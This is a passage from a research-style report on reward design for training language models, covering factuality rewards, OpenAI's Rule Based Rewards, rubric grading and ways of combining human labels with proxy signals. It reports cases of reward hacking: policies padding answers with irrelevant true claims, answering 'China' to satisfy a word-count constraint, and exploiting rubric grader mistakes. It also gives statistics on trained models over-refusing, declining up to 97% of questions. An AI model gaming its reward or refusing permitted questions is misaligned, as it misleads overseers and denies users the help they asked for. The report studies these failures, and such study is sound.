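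A weight of 0.1 could have such a large effect because the responses were already long. At the averages in the fourth row, a policy would need about 22 more true claims to gain 0.1 from the first term. The same weight offers much less protection for a short response, where going from three true claims to twelve gains 0.17, more than the 0.1 lost from the judge. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward that weights three terms equally: relevance, the share of claims that a judge considers verifiable, and the share that match the model's own reasoning.

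Repetition can inflate a claim count too. In one of Amatya and colleagues' examples, VeriScore counted "was a community leader" twice because the second version contained a typo. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes grouping claims with the same meaning, scoring one from each group, and weighting it by its importance in the response.

### An independent test of five methods

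Chen and colleagues measured their 23-point gain in precision with VeriScore, which also supplied the training reward, although they used different models to run it in the final evaluation. Amatya and colleagues tested this method, which they call FactGRPO, alongside four others. Each had published gains, but no two studies had used the same combination of model, data and metric.

The researchers trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used VeriScore to score 490 biographies and 248 answers to fact-seeking instructions. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions about obscure facts and 817 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions.

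| Method | What the training favours | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography | SimpleQA questions declined | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 35.1% | 12.0 | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | Responses with higher precision, in pairs | 33.8% | 10.6 | 85.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | Responses and sentences labelled as factual | 34.3% | 11.7 | 81.3% | 43.5% |
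| KnowRL | Correct answers, refusals, supported reasoning | 28.1% | 11.3 | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | The formula above | 34.2% | 10.1 | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | Answers suited to an estimate of what the model knows | 37.4% | 0.4 | 0.0% | 17.0% |

No method significantly outperformed the untrained model, with two weak exceptions. FAITH had significantly higher precision on biographies after an automatic filter removed irrelevant claims, but its biographies averaged only three words. With the same filter, FactGRPO's F1 on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but the significance of this gain depends on the target number of claims. The researchers set the target at 20, the median in an earlier set of responses. Adding FactGRPO's responses to that set raises the median to 23, and with that target the gain is no longer significant.

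They also found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the reward was higher for responses with more of them. They describe this as reward hacking. The reward can be hacked in this way, but the evidence that this policy learned to do it is weak. Among the methods that wrote long answers, the share of biographies with irrelevant claims ranged from 36% to 46%, and FactGRPO's was the lowest. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered its precision on biographies by 4 points, compared with 7 for the untrained model, though on the fact-seeking instructions it lost the most of any method. The filter is also too strict. In the human audit, the two researchers confirmed only 55% of the claims it had labelled irrelevant.

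Most importantly, training raised FactGRPO's average reward by only 0.014. The run lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and updated a small add-on to the network (a LoRA adapter) instead of all its weights. In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction of the original experiment, biography precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method with only about a tenth of the original training, so their results don't show how it performs at full length.

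Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, provide some evidence that such a reward can achieve more. They used a continuous VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own method. It raised average F1 on five benchmarks from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but slightly lowered it for two smaller Qwen models. VeriScore was again both the reward and the evaluation metric, and it does not penalise irrelevant claims.

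The reproduction has other limits. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on one fairly small model, and had to use substitutes for parts the original teams hadn't released. Some published results held up in their original settings. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 F1 points higher than the model it was trained from, and FLAME again improved factuality at 70 billion parameters, though its claim that the method doesn't reduce helpfulness did not hold up.

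The large losses on TruthfulQA are weaker evidence about the rewards than the table suggests, because most of these methods begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses before any reward is used. FactGRPO's accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% after that stage. FAITH's average biography had shrunk from 274 words to 3, and reinforcement learning left it at 3. FAITH's reward accepts incomplete answers, but the policy had already learned to be brief from the short answers it imitated.

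### Rewarding "I don't know"

Under Chen and colleagues' formula, a plain "I don't know" contains no claims and gets nothing from the first two terms. This is another incentive for a policy to pad its response when it lacks the answer. A FactGRPO model trained without the relevance term was asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez. Its response began with a statement that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do, the names of three famous ones and an apology. The factual term gave this response 0.93, all of which came from the filler.

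*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards refusals directly. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It adds 1 or −1 for format, plus the share of factual claims in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. Ignoring the format and factual-claim terms, a policy that answers correctly with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 when it attempts an answer. Declining earns 1, so answering has the higher expected reward only when p is above 2/3.

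Rewarding agreement with a knowledge base makes refusal the obvious choice for hard questions. On 300 SimpleQA questions, training cut a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The share of correct answers stayed at 1.7%, or five questions. This is still an improvement, since a user may well prefer an admission of ignorance to an invented answer.

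Most of the gain on SimpleQA seems to have come from rewarding the model for declining to answer, and the knowledge base contributed little. With points for answers and refusals but no fact-checking, wrong answers were already down to 60.7%. With fact-checking but no such points, they were at 80.7%, higher than the 74.0% from rewarding format alone. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, adding fact-checking to the full set of points raised wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%.

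How often a model learns to refuse depends on details of its training. When Amatya and colleagues tested the model that Ren and colleagues had released, it declined 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10% before training. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the metric counts only answered questions, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Amatya and colleagues also did their own training runs. Four that used the released learning rate or skipped the initial supervised stage produced models that refused at least 97% of the time. A run with the published settings and the supervised stage produced a model that hardly refused.

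A scoring method can also penalize abstention unfairly. Luo and colleagues tested methods that teach a model to abstain, and their average F1 was between 24 and 44, compared with 61 to 67 for the untrained models. But a refusal contains no supported claims, so it scores zero even if an answer would have been full of errors. The team's own method lets the model give a partial answer. The model marks steps of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then drops or softens the unreliable parts in its answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.8 with this method, nearly four points higher than with the VeriScore reward.

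### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) removes the incentive to pad by giving a response 1 if the retrieved evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise. Twelve supported claims then earn the same reward as three, and each additional claim adds a risk of getting 0. If every claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the expected reward falls from 0.86 for a three-claim response to 0.54 for a twelve-claim response. Under S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total, it would rise from 0.71 to 0.88.

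The KL penalty has to counter this pull towards short, safe answers. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. With only two possible rewards, all fully supported responses get the same boost, so a detailed correct answer stays as likely relative to a brief one as it was before training. The design is also meant to preserve responses such as "I do not know" when the model doesn't know the answer.

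An all-or-nothing reward gives a response with one error in thirty claims the same zero as one with twenty, so a policy whose every attempt contains a mistake can't learn which attempt was better. At a precision of 35%, most biographies would contain a mistake. But a single verdict leaves less room for small scoring errors to add up. Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on four models, and the average F1 scores were never more than 0.7 points apart. This suggests that the choice matters less than the difference in incentives would imply, though F1 doesn't measure irrelevant padding, where the two should differ most.

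### Using the model's own verified knowledge

Li and colleagues, at Baidu, do all their searching for evidence before training starts. They sample eight responses to each question from the base model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and unimportant claims from the supported ones, and the rest form a checklist for that question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true.

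During reinforcement learning, each checklist item is consistent with the response, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward includes recall, the share of all items that are consistent, and precision, the share of addressed items that are consistent. A third term averages the small model's truth estimates over the response's claims. The researchers add a format reward, a length penalty and, at a weight of 0.1, a conventional reward model's score for general quality. Computing the factual part takes about 2 seconds per response, compared with 11 for VeriScore under similar conditions.

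The balance between these terms has large effects. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with the truth estimate as its only factual reward, its precision on LongWiki, a set of questions with long answers, rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but its recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37. On a harder benchmark called Factory, an automatic judge preferred its responses to the base model's only 15% of the time. With the checklist alone, the win rate on Factory was 82%, but LongWiki precision dropped slightly, to 0.42. The final mixture gave a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.68 on LongWiki, and a win rate of 66% on Factory.

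A checklist gives some protection against padding, because facts about immigration law don't count towards recall unless they were on the list for that question. But if the base model already pads its answers, true filler can end up on the checklist, and the truth estimate still rewards any safe statement. The method also can't teach the policy facts that the base model hasn't learned. Li and colleagues say this is deliberate, because they want the model to express what it has already learned. Facts that the base model has learned but happened to leave out of all eight attempts are missing from the checklist too.

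## What does following written rules reward?

In the laptop example, the response that recited twelve policy facts got full marks for rule adherence because the shop had no rule requiring the assistant to answer the question. A rule-adherence score depends on which rules were written down and how reliably they are checked, and a better checker can't make up for a missing rule.

### Three ways to check a rule

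Ordinary code can check some rules exactly. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check what language a text is in, whether it is all in capitals, and how often a keyword or an emoji appears. Such checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but code like this can't check whether a refusal sounds judgemental.

For rules that need judgement, a developer can train a model on people's verdicts. DeepMind did this for its chatbot Sparrow, which Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Sparrow had 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. The researchers showed each participant one rule and asked them to steer the conversation to try to make Sparrow break it, then record whether it had. A rule reward model learned to predict these verdicts, while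 other reward models learned from people's choices between responses. The researchers then trained Sparrow against both kinds of reward model.

When people tried to make the finished chatbot break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. That figure is uncertain because raters didn't always agree on what counted as a violation. The approach also needed a lot of labour, with DeepMind collecting more than 14,000 annotated conversations, according to Mu and colleagues.

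In a third approach, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model apply the rules. Their method, Rule Based Rewards, splits a policy into short statements about a response and asks the model whether each one is true. The researchers had noticed that language models were more accurate when answering narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when rating a response against a whole policy.

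### From a policy to a reward

The process starts with a written content policy, which sorts users' requests into categories, and a written behaviour policy, which assigns each category a type of response. In these experiments the categories covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. In a hard refusal, the model should apologise briefly and say that it can't help. In a soft refusal, which the policy prescribes for someone who talks of harming themselves, it should acknowledge the person's emotional state and decline to provide methods. The model should comply fully with other requests, including some that only mention harmful material, such as a request to classify a hateful sentence.

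The researchers turned these policies into true-or-false statements called propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology", "the response expresses an inability to comply" and "the response contains judgemental language". Rules specify which combinations of these are good. An ideal hard refusal declines without judging the user, and a response that provides the forbidden content is unacceptable even if it is polite.

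A grader read the request, the response and one proposition, and answered yes or no. The reward used the probabilities the grader assigned to those two words, so a response might get 0.9 for "judgemental" instead of a yes. The researchers also multiplied the relevant probabilities together to estimate how likely the response was to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. Each response had 18 to 23 of these numbers in total, depending on the type of response the request called for.

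The researchers tuned the grader's instructions on 518 responses they had labelled by hand. The accuracy of four graders on these responses rose with model size, from 44%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 68%, 75% and 94%. The 94% may be slightly too high because the researchers tuned and tested on the same responses. Policies trained with small graders refused too many safe requests, apparently because those graders mostly encouraged refusal.

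To decide how much each number should count, the researchers had a language model write responses in a known order of quality. For a request that the policy should refuse, the language model wrote one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one response with the forbidden content. Automatic filters checked that each response had the intended traits. This gave four ranked responses for each of about 6,700 prompts without anyone ranking them by hand.

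As in the first section, the total reward adds the grader's weighted numbers to the helpfulness reward model's score:

R_tot = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i.

Fitting adjusts the weights to reduce the following loss, averaged over pairs of responses to the same prompt:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse) − R_tot(better)).

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose R_rm gives a plain refusal 0.40 and a judgemental one 0.60, and the grader's probabilities for "judgemental" are 0.1 and 0.9. Without the rule, the loss is 1 + 0.60 − 0.40 = 1.20. With a weight of −1.5 on "judgemental", the plain refusal gets 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 and the judgemental one gets 0.60 − 1.35 = −0.75. The plain refusal now leads by 1, so the loss is zero.

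With so few weights to fit, about 300 prompts per category were enough to rank nearly all the responses correctly.

### How well the rules worked

Mu and colleagues compared three policies of about GPT-4's size. One was trained without safety data, one with human safety ratings, and one with the rules. For the human-ratings policy, they reported results after repairing its data by adding low-rated refusals to all the safe prompts, so this is a different version from the one described earlier that refused every safe request.

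Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which policy had produced them. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it. The last column gives the F1 score from the automatic grader on a different set of prompts.

| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1, people judging | F1, grader judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
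| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 94.4 |

The policy trained with rules scored clearly higher on F1 than the one trained on human feedback, but F1 weighs unsafe answers and needless refusals about equally. A developer who worries much more about unsafe answers might still choose the human-feedback policy, because it gave none.

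The lead over the helpfulness-only policy was 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, and only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal. The difference was larger on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, where Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, classified as safe 86% of responses from the helpfulness-only policy, 95% from the policy trained with rules, and 99% from the policy trained with human ratings.

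### Following a policy doesn't show that it is right

These results measure how closely a model follows OpenAI's example policy. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy, and they do not address how it should be designed. The policy determines the propositions, the ranking of the synthetic responses and the standard for the final evaluation. Researchers who knew the policy extremely well judged the responses, so they could catch the grader's mistakes, but their task did not include questioning the policy.

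Suppose the shop's policy tells the assistant to refuse all returns of opened laptops, although the law lets customers return faulty ones. A customer with a faulty laptop asks for her money back, and the assistant politely refuses. A perfect grader would give the refusal full marks, and so would a human evaluator applying the same policy. More training would make the assistant refuse such customers more reliably. To find the error, the shop would need judgements from people who aren't applying the policy, such as the customers or a lawyer.

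Even people who accept a policy can apply it differently. When OpenAI's automatic labeller marked a prompt as one to comply with, human labellers put it in another category 15% of the time.

### Choosing a few rules from many

As a rulebook grows, more of its rules are irrelevant to any one response. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, started with 100 safety rules and picked five for each pair of responses, favoring rules on which the two responses differed most and rules closer in meaning to the prompt. For example, if a language model rates the responses 0.9 and 0.2 on a privacy rule but 0.8 and 0.8 on a violence rule, only the privacy rule helps to choose between them.

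Finding the rules with the largest differences means rating both responses on all 100, which is the work that choosing a few rules is meant to avoid. The researchers therefore did this once, for 63,000 pairs, and trained a small model to predict the best five rules for new pairs. A language model then rated each response on those five rules, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one in the reward model's training data. A large difference can also come from a bad rating, so this method will tend to pick badly rated rules too.

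The researchers started from an existing reward model and trained it on 1,000 pairs labelled this way. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the right response, rose from 92.7% to 95.1%. Labels based on all 100 rules gave 93.9%, and labels based on five random rules gave 93.3%.

Most of the improvement came from 136 questions that a model should decline to answer, where accuracy rose from 77.2% to 91.2%. On 250 safe questions that only sounded dangerous, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.2%. When Li and colleagues replaced the human labels on 5,000 existing comparisons with labels from their method, overall accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.7%, but accuracy on the safe questions again fell, from 94.0% to 89.6%. All the rules in the pool were about safety, which may explain why the labels favoured refusing.

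### Rubrics and grader error

A rubric takes the idea further by giving each prompt its own list of weighted criteria. A rubric for the laptop question might give 5 points for stating whether the customer can return it, 3 for offering an alternative and 2 for mentioning the deadline. A response that meets the first two criteria earns 8 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.8. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on open questions in subjects such as medicine, where there is often no single correct answer to check against.

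In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested how far such rewards can be trusted. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A reference panel of three more capable models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the results.

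A rising reward can reflect better answers, or answers that fool the grader more often. To separate the two, the researchers looked at criteria for which the policy had only just started to get credit. Every 25 training steps, on 300 test prompts, they computed

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

where the sums run over all criteria. Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. Suppose the grader newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

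| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The untrained model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria by weight, so a grader that agreed with the panel 83% of the time had many more chances to give undeserved credit than to withhold credit that was due. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of all medical criteria before the policy was trained, and training then made responses that exploited such mistakes more common. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave better answers, but their exploitation rates rose by about the same amount.

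The rising rate may overstate how much the policy learned to fool the grader. A criterion counts as new if it had no credit 25 steps earlier, even if it had credit before that. When a policy runs out of real improvements, a larger share of its new credits will come from borderline criteria that the grader scores inconsistently, so the rate can rise even if the policy hasn't learned any new way to fool the grader.

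Other measurements, however, show the policy getting slightly worse. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 while the training grader's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 and didn't decline much. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers, so these scores also depend on a model's judgment.

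The researchers had language models sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by type. In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit when the response met only part of a criterion, for example if the rubric asked for a refusal with a reason and the response only refused. In 35%, it credited something the response only implied or didn't support, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

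The amount of error that remains under the strong grader is less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts, who had marked whether responses from older GPT-4 models met each criterion. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement (the F1 score averaged over passes and failures), the strong grader scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, so by this test they were hardly better, and the panel may be wrong when it rejects a credit that the strong grader gave. The weak grader scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, so these results support the contrast between the two runs better than they support the exact percentages.

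### What the rubric leaves out

If grader error were the only problem, training with a good enough grader should produce better answers. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare the final policy from the strong-grader medical run with the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without it. On the 432 prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner, the panel picked the trained policy 86% of the time with the rubric, but picked the untrained model 82% of the time without it.

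They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement. Nobody can list every way an answer might mislead, whereas it is easy to list facts it should contain. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the responses met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria fell from 52% to 50%. The average response grew from about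 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims. Rewards that count claims encourage similar padding, but a rubric specifies which facts earn credit.

The preference for the untrained model is weaker evidence than it first appears. The judges had no rubric, but they were instructed to score conciseness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They were therefore bound to penalize the trained policy's long answers. Patients may well share these preferences, but no patients or doctors compared the two models.

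The loss also varied with the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the same trained policy's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the untrained model's, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. The HealthBench questions probably led to less rambling, since the policy's answers grew by a factor of 1.7 there and by nearly 3 on the original prompts. The researchers suggest that HealthBench's more balanced rubrics account for such smaller effects, but the rubrics can't explain these ratings, because the judges didn't see them and the policy hadn't trained on them.

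Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with more balanced rubrics, so the link between missing criteria and worse answers is a correlation. They also ran each configuration only once. Overall quality fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one, but it still fell. In medicine it dropped by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31.

### When the rules leave out the task

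Omissions are easiest to see when code checks the rules, because there is little grader error. Goldstein and colleagues, at AI21 Labs, trained the same kind of 7-billion-parameter model on IFTrain, a public dataset whose prompts combine an ordinary request with constraints on wording or format. The reward is 1 if the response satisfies every constraint and 1/256 otherwise, whether or not the response fulfils the request.

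After 180 training steps, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, and the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and 38% of responses scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times. The model's entire response was "China", and it received the full score.

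The task in LIFT-Train, the team's own training set, is to write a document on a given topic. Its reward combines constraints that code checks with content criteria that a language model judges. Under this reward, the median response length stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no high-scoring response had fewer than 30 words. On AdvancedIF, an outside test based on expert-written rubrics, the IFTrain model's score fell from 39.2% to 37.4%, while the LIFT-Train model's score rose slightly to 40.1%.

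The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the content criteria. LIFT-Train's prompts ask for documents on encyclopaedia topics, while IFTrain's come from WildChat conversations, some of which need only a short answer. The researchers also tried a version of LIFT-Train with prompts in IFTrain's format. Its responses didn't collapse either, but its topics still differed from IFTrain's.

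The new reward also leaves some room for hacking. Its scoring formula gives 10% of the weight to the document's outline and 90% to everything else, including code-checked constraints such as keyword counts. If a task has equal numbers of code-checked constraints and content criteria, a document that passes all the constraints but fails all the content criteria still earns about 0.55, although Goldstein and colleagues say that a document that satisfies the formatting constraints but has no meaningful content would earn almost nothing.

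Content criteria also reintroduce grader error. People labelled 305 of these judgements and found that 78 of the passages failed their criterion. The language model that supplies the reward had accepted 45 of those 78, even though it was given only the relevant passage and one criterion at a time. When given the whole document and the full list of instructions, it accepted 68.

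## How are human labels and proxy signals combined?

In the laptop example, the shop added a score learned from human labels to its three proxies, and the ranking depended on an arbitrary choice of scale. Developers can also combine human labels and proxies earlier, either in the data that trains the reward model or when deciding which responses to show a person. Each method relies on an assumption that may not hold.

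| Method | Where the signals meet | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | One training set for the reward model | The proxy's labels are right often enough to learn from |
| Weak supervision | An estimated label for each example | The sources make independent errors, or the developer has modelled how their errors are related |
| Anchoring | An estimate of value from user behaviour | One kind of feedback has a known meaning |
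| Weighted sum | The reward for each response | A gain on one score makes up for a loss on another |
| Gate | The reward for each response | The score that decides what counts is reliable near its threshold |
| Routing | The choice of cases that people judge | The automatic signals show where they are likely to be wrong |

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

To combine a comparison, a re-prompt and a written rule, a developer has to know what each implies about a response. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one interpretation for all of them. They write about robots, but the idea is general. A person wants something, which they represent as a hidden reward r, and every piece of feedback is a choice that the person made partly because of r. To use the feedback, the developer specifies the set of options C that the person had and a function ψ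 that translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in C. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and at very high values the person almost always picks the best one. With two responses as the options and β at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

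The options a person chooses between are often implicit. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that the person would rather it stop than do whatever it was about to do. A spotless carpet is also evidence of a preference, since people must have been walking around it.

The formula can model re-prompts as a choice between asking again and leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer got a response worth 0.4 to her, expects a second attempt to be worth 0.9, and counts the effort of typing as 0.3. Asking again is then worth 0.6, and with β = 5 the probability that she does so is sigmoid(5 × (0.6 − 0.4)) = 0.73. If the first response had been worth 0.8, the probability would be 0.27. It would also be 0.27 if the first response was worth 0.4 but she expected only 0.5 from a second attempt, so in this model too, silence can mean either that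 the response was good or that she expected little from another try.

Jeon and colleagues treat a hand-written reward as evidence about the true one, because its designer presumably picked it for the behaviour it produced in the situations they had in mind. By the same reasoning, the shop's rules are good evidence about the complaints their author expected, but weak evidence about polite goodbyes, which the author probably never considered.

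With several pieces of feedback, the developer multiplies their probabilities:

P(c₁, …, c_n | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(c_n | r).

The multiplication is valid only if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once r is fixed, a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition. A source that picks the better of two responses 70% of the time adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of its choice, and a source that is right 75% of the time adds 1.10. Unlike the shop's equal weights, these weights reflect how accurate each source is. They also depend on the developer's model of the person, and Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model, a robot can infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

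### Pooling the training data

The simplest method puts every labelled pair into one dataset and trains one reward model on it. In an early example, *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft started with 905,000 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of websites where users vote on one another's answers. Upvotes are deliberate judgements, but they are noisy because people vote for many reasons and popular answers attract still more votes.

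The researchers added five kinds of constructed pair, each with a known intended winner:

- an answer to the question over an answer to a related question
- an answer that ChatGPT wrote with search results over one it wrote without them
- a sound answer over a version with believable false claims
- an answer based on relevant documents over one based on irrelevant documents
- a merger of the two most upvoted answers over answers with fewer votes

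The researchers used a small amount of human labelling to filter a large amount of automatic labelling. People first checked samples of each kind of pair, and the researchers dropped any kind in which people preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time.

The loss had the same form as the one Mu and colleagues used to fit their rules' weights, but the better answer's required lead varied from pair to pair instead of always being 1. For upvoted pairs, it was the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of votes, so 100 votes against 10 required a lead of 1, and 20 against 10 required a lead of 0.30. Constructed pairs had a fixed lead of 0.25, roughly the lead required when one answer has 1.8 times as many votes as the other.

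Each version of the reward model started from the same 220-million-parameter T5 model and trained for 16,000 steps, so versions that used more kinds of pairs didn't train for longer. At least three people then judged each pair of answers that language models had written to 500 difficult questions.

| Training data | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 38.3% |
| Upvotes and relevance pairs | 34.2% |
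| The above and pairs with and without search results | 56.5% |
| All kinds of pair | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 as judge, for comparison | 65.4% |

Upvotes alone did worse than random guessing. The big improvement came with the first pairs in which a language model had written both answers, so some of it may come from exposure to that writing style rather than from the principle behind the pairs. The lead over GPT-4 is small, and GPT-4 rated 8.9% of cases as ties.

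Results were weaker on a second human-labelled test, which used 17,622 pairs of answers from WebGPT, an earlier system that browsed the web. Agreement with the human labels rose from 51.1% with upvotes only to 58.1% with all the training pairs, but always choosing the longer answer scored 56.7%. Rosset and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of these models, so the results concern only scoring.

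### Estimating how accurate each source is

When developers pool labels into one dataset, they accept each label as it stands. Weak supervision instead treats the true label as unknown and assumes that any source may give a wrong label or none at all. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) explains that the main difficulty is resolving disagreements between sources without knowing the true labels.

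*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) describes a common solution. Each voter has an unknown rate of voting yes when the true answer is yes, and another of voting no when it is no. The method assumes that votes are independent given the true answer, then searches for rates that reproduce how often each voter votes yes and how often each pair agrees. This search can use all the unlabelled data.

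A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose voter i is right with probability p_i, whichever answer is true. If two voters make independent errors, then

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

With three voters there are three such equations and three unknowns. If voters 1 and 2 agree on 62% of cases, 1 and 3 on 59%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, the left-hand sides are 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12. Then 2p₁ − 1 is the square root of 0.24 × 0.18 / 0.12, which is 0.6, so voter 1 is right 80% of the time. Voters 2 and 3 are right 70% and 65% of the time. The developer has to assume that the voters are right more than half the time, because accuracies of 20%, 30% and 35% would produce the same agreement.

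*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers* adapts Weaver, a system introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025). Weaver combines votes from reward models and language-model judges to decide whether a candidate solution is correct. Such models tend to accept too many wrong answers when used alone.

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) applies weak supervision to preferences. It uses simple heuristics based on patterns in a tenth of the training data. One picks the response with more numbers, another the one with more positive sentiment, and a third the one with less varied vocabulary. Some of the patterns weren't statistically significant, but the study kept those heuristics on the grounds that the method would weight each one by its accuracy and its correlation with the others. Even a well-estimated weight only describes existing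 responses, so it doesn't show that adding numbers to a response would make people like it more.

### When three signals are really one

Suppose three proxies, each 70% accurate, favour response B, and one human label, 75% accurate, favours response A. Before seeing any of this, the developer thinks A and B equally likely to be better. If all four sources make independent errors, the odds in favour of B are

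(0.7/0.3)³ × (0.25/0.75) = 12.70 × 0.333 = 4.23,

which is a probability of 0.81. The proxies outvote the person.

Now suppose the three proxies are copies of one underlying cue. Perhaps the knowledge-base checker, the rule grader and the re-prompt predictor all favour the longer response, and B is longer. Their three votes contain only one vote's worth of evidence, so the odds are

(0.7/0.3) × (0.25/0.75) = 2.33 × 0.333 = 0.78,

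which is a probability of 0.44, and A is more likely to be better. The accuracies are correct in both calculations. The error in the first comes entirely from assuming independence, which counts the same cue three times.

Human labels can reveal the mistake if the developer asks people to judge a sample of pairs that the proxies have already scored, then looks at the pairs where all three proxies agree.

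| | If the proxies are independent | If they are copies |
|---|---|---|
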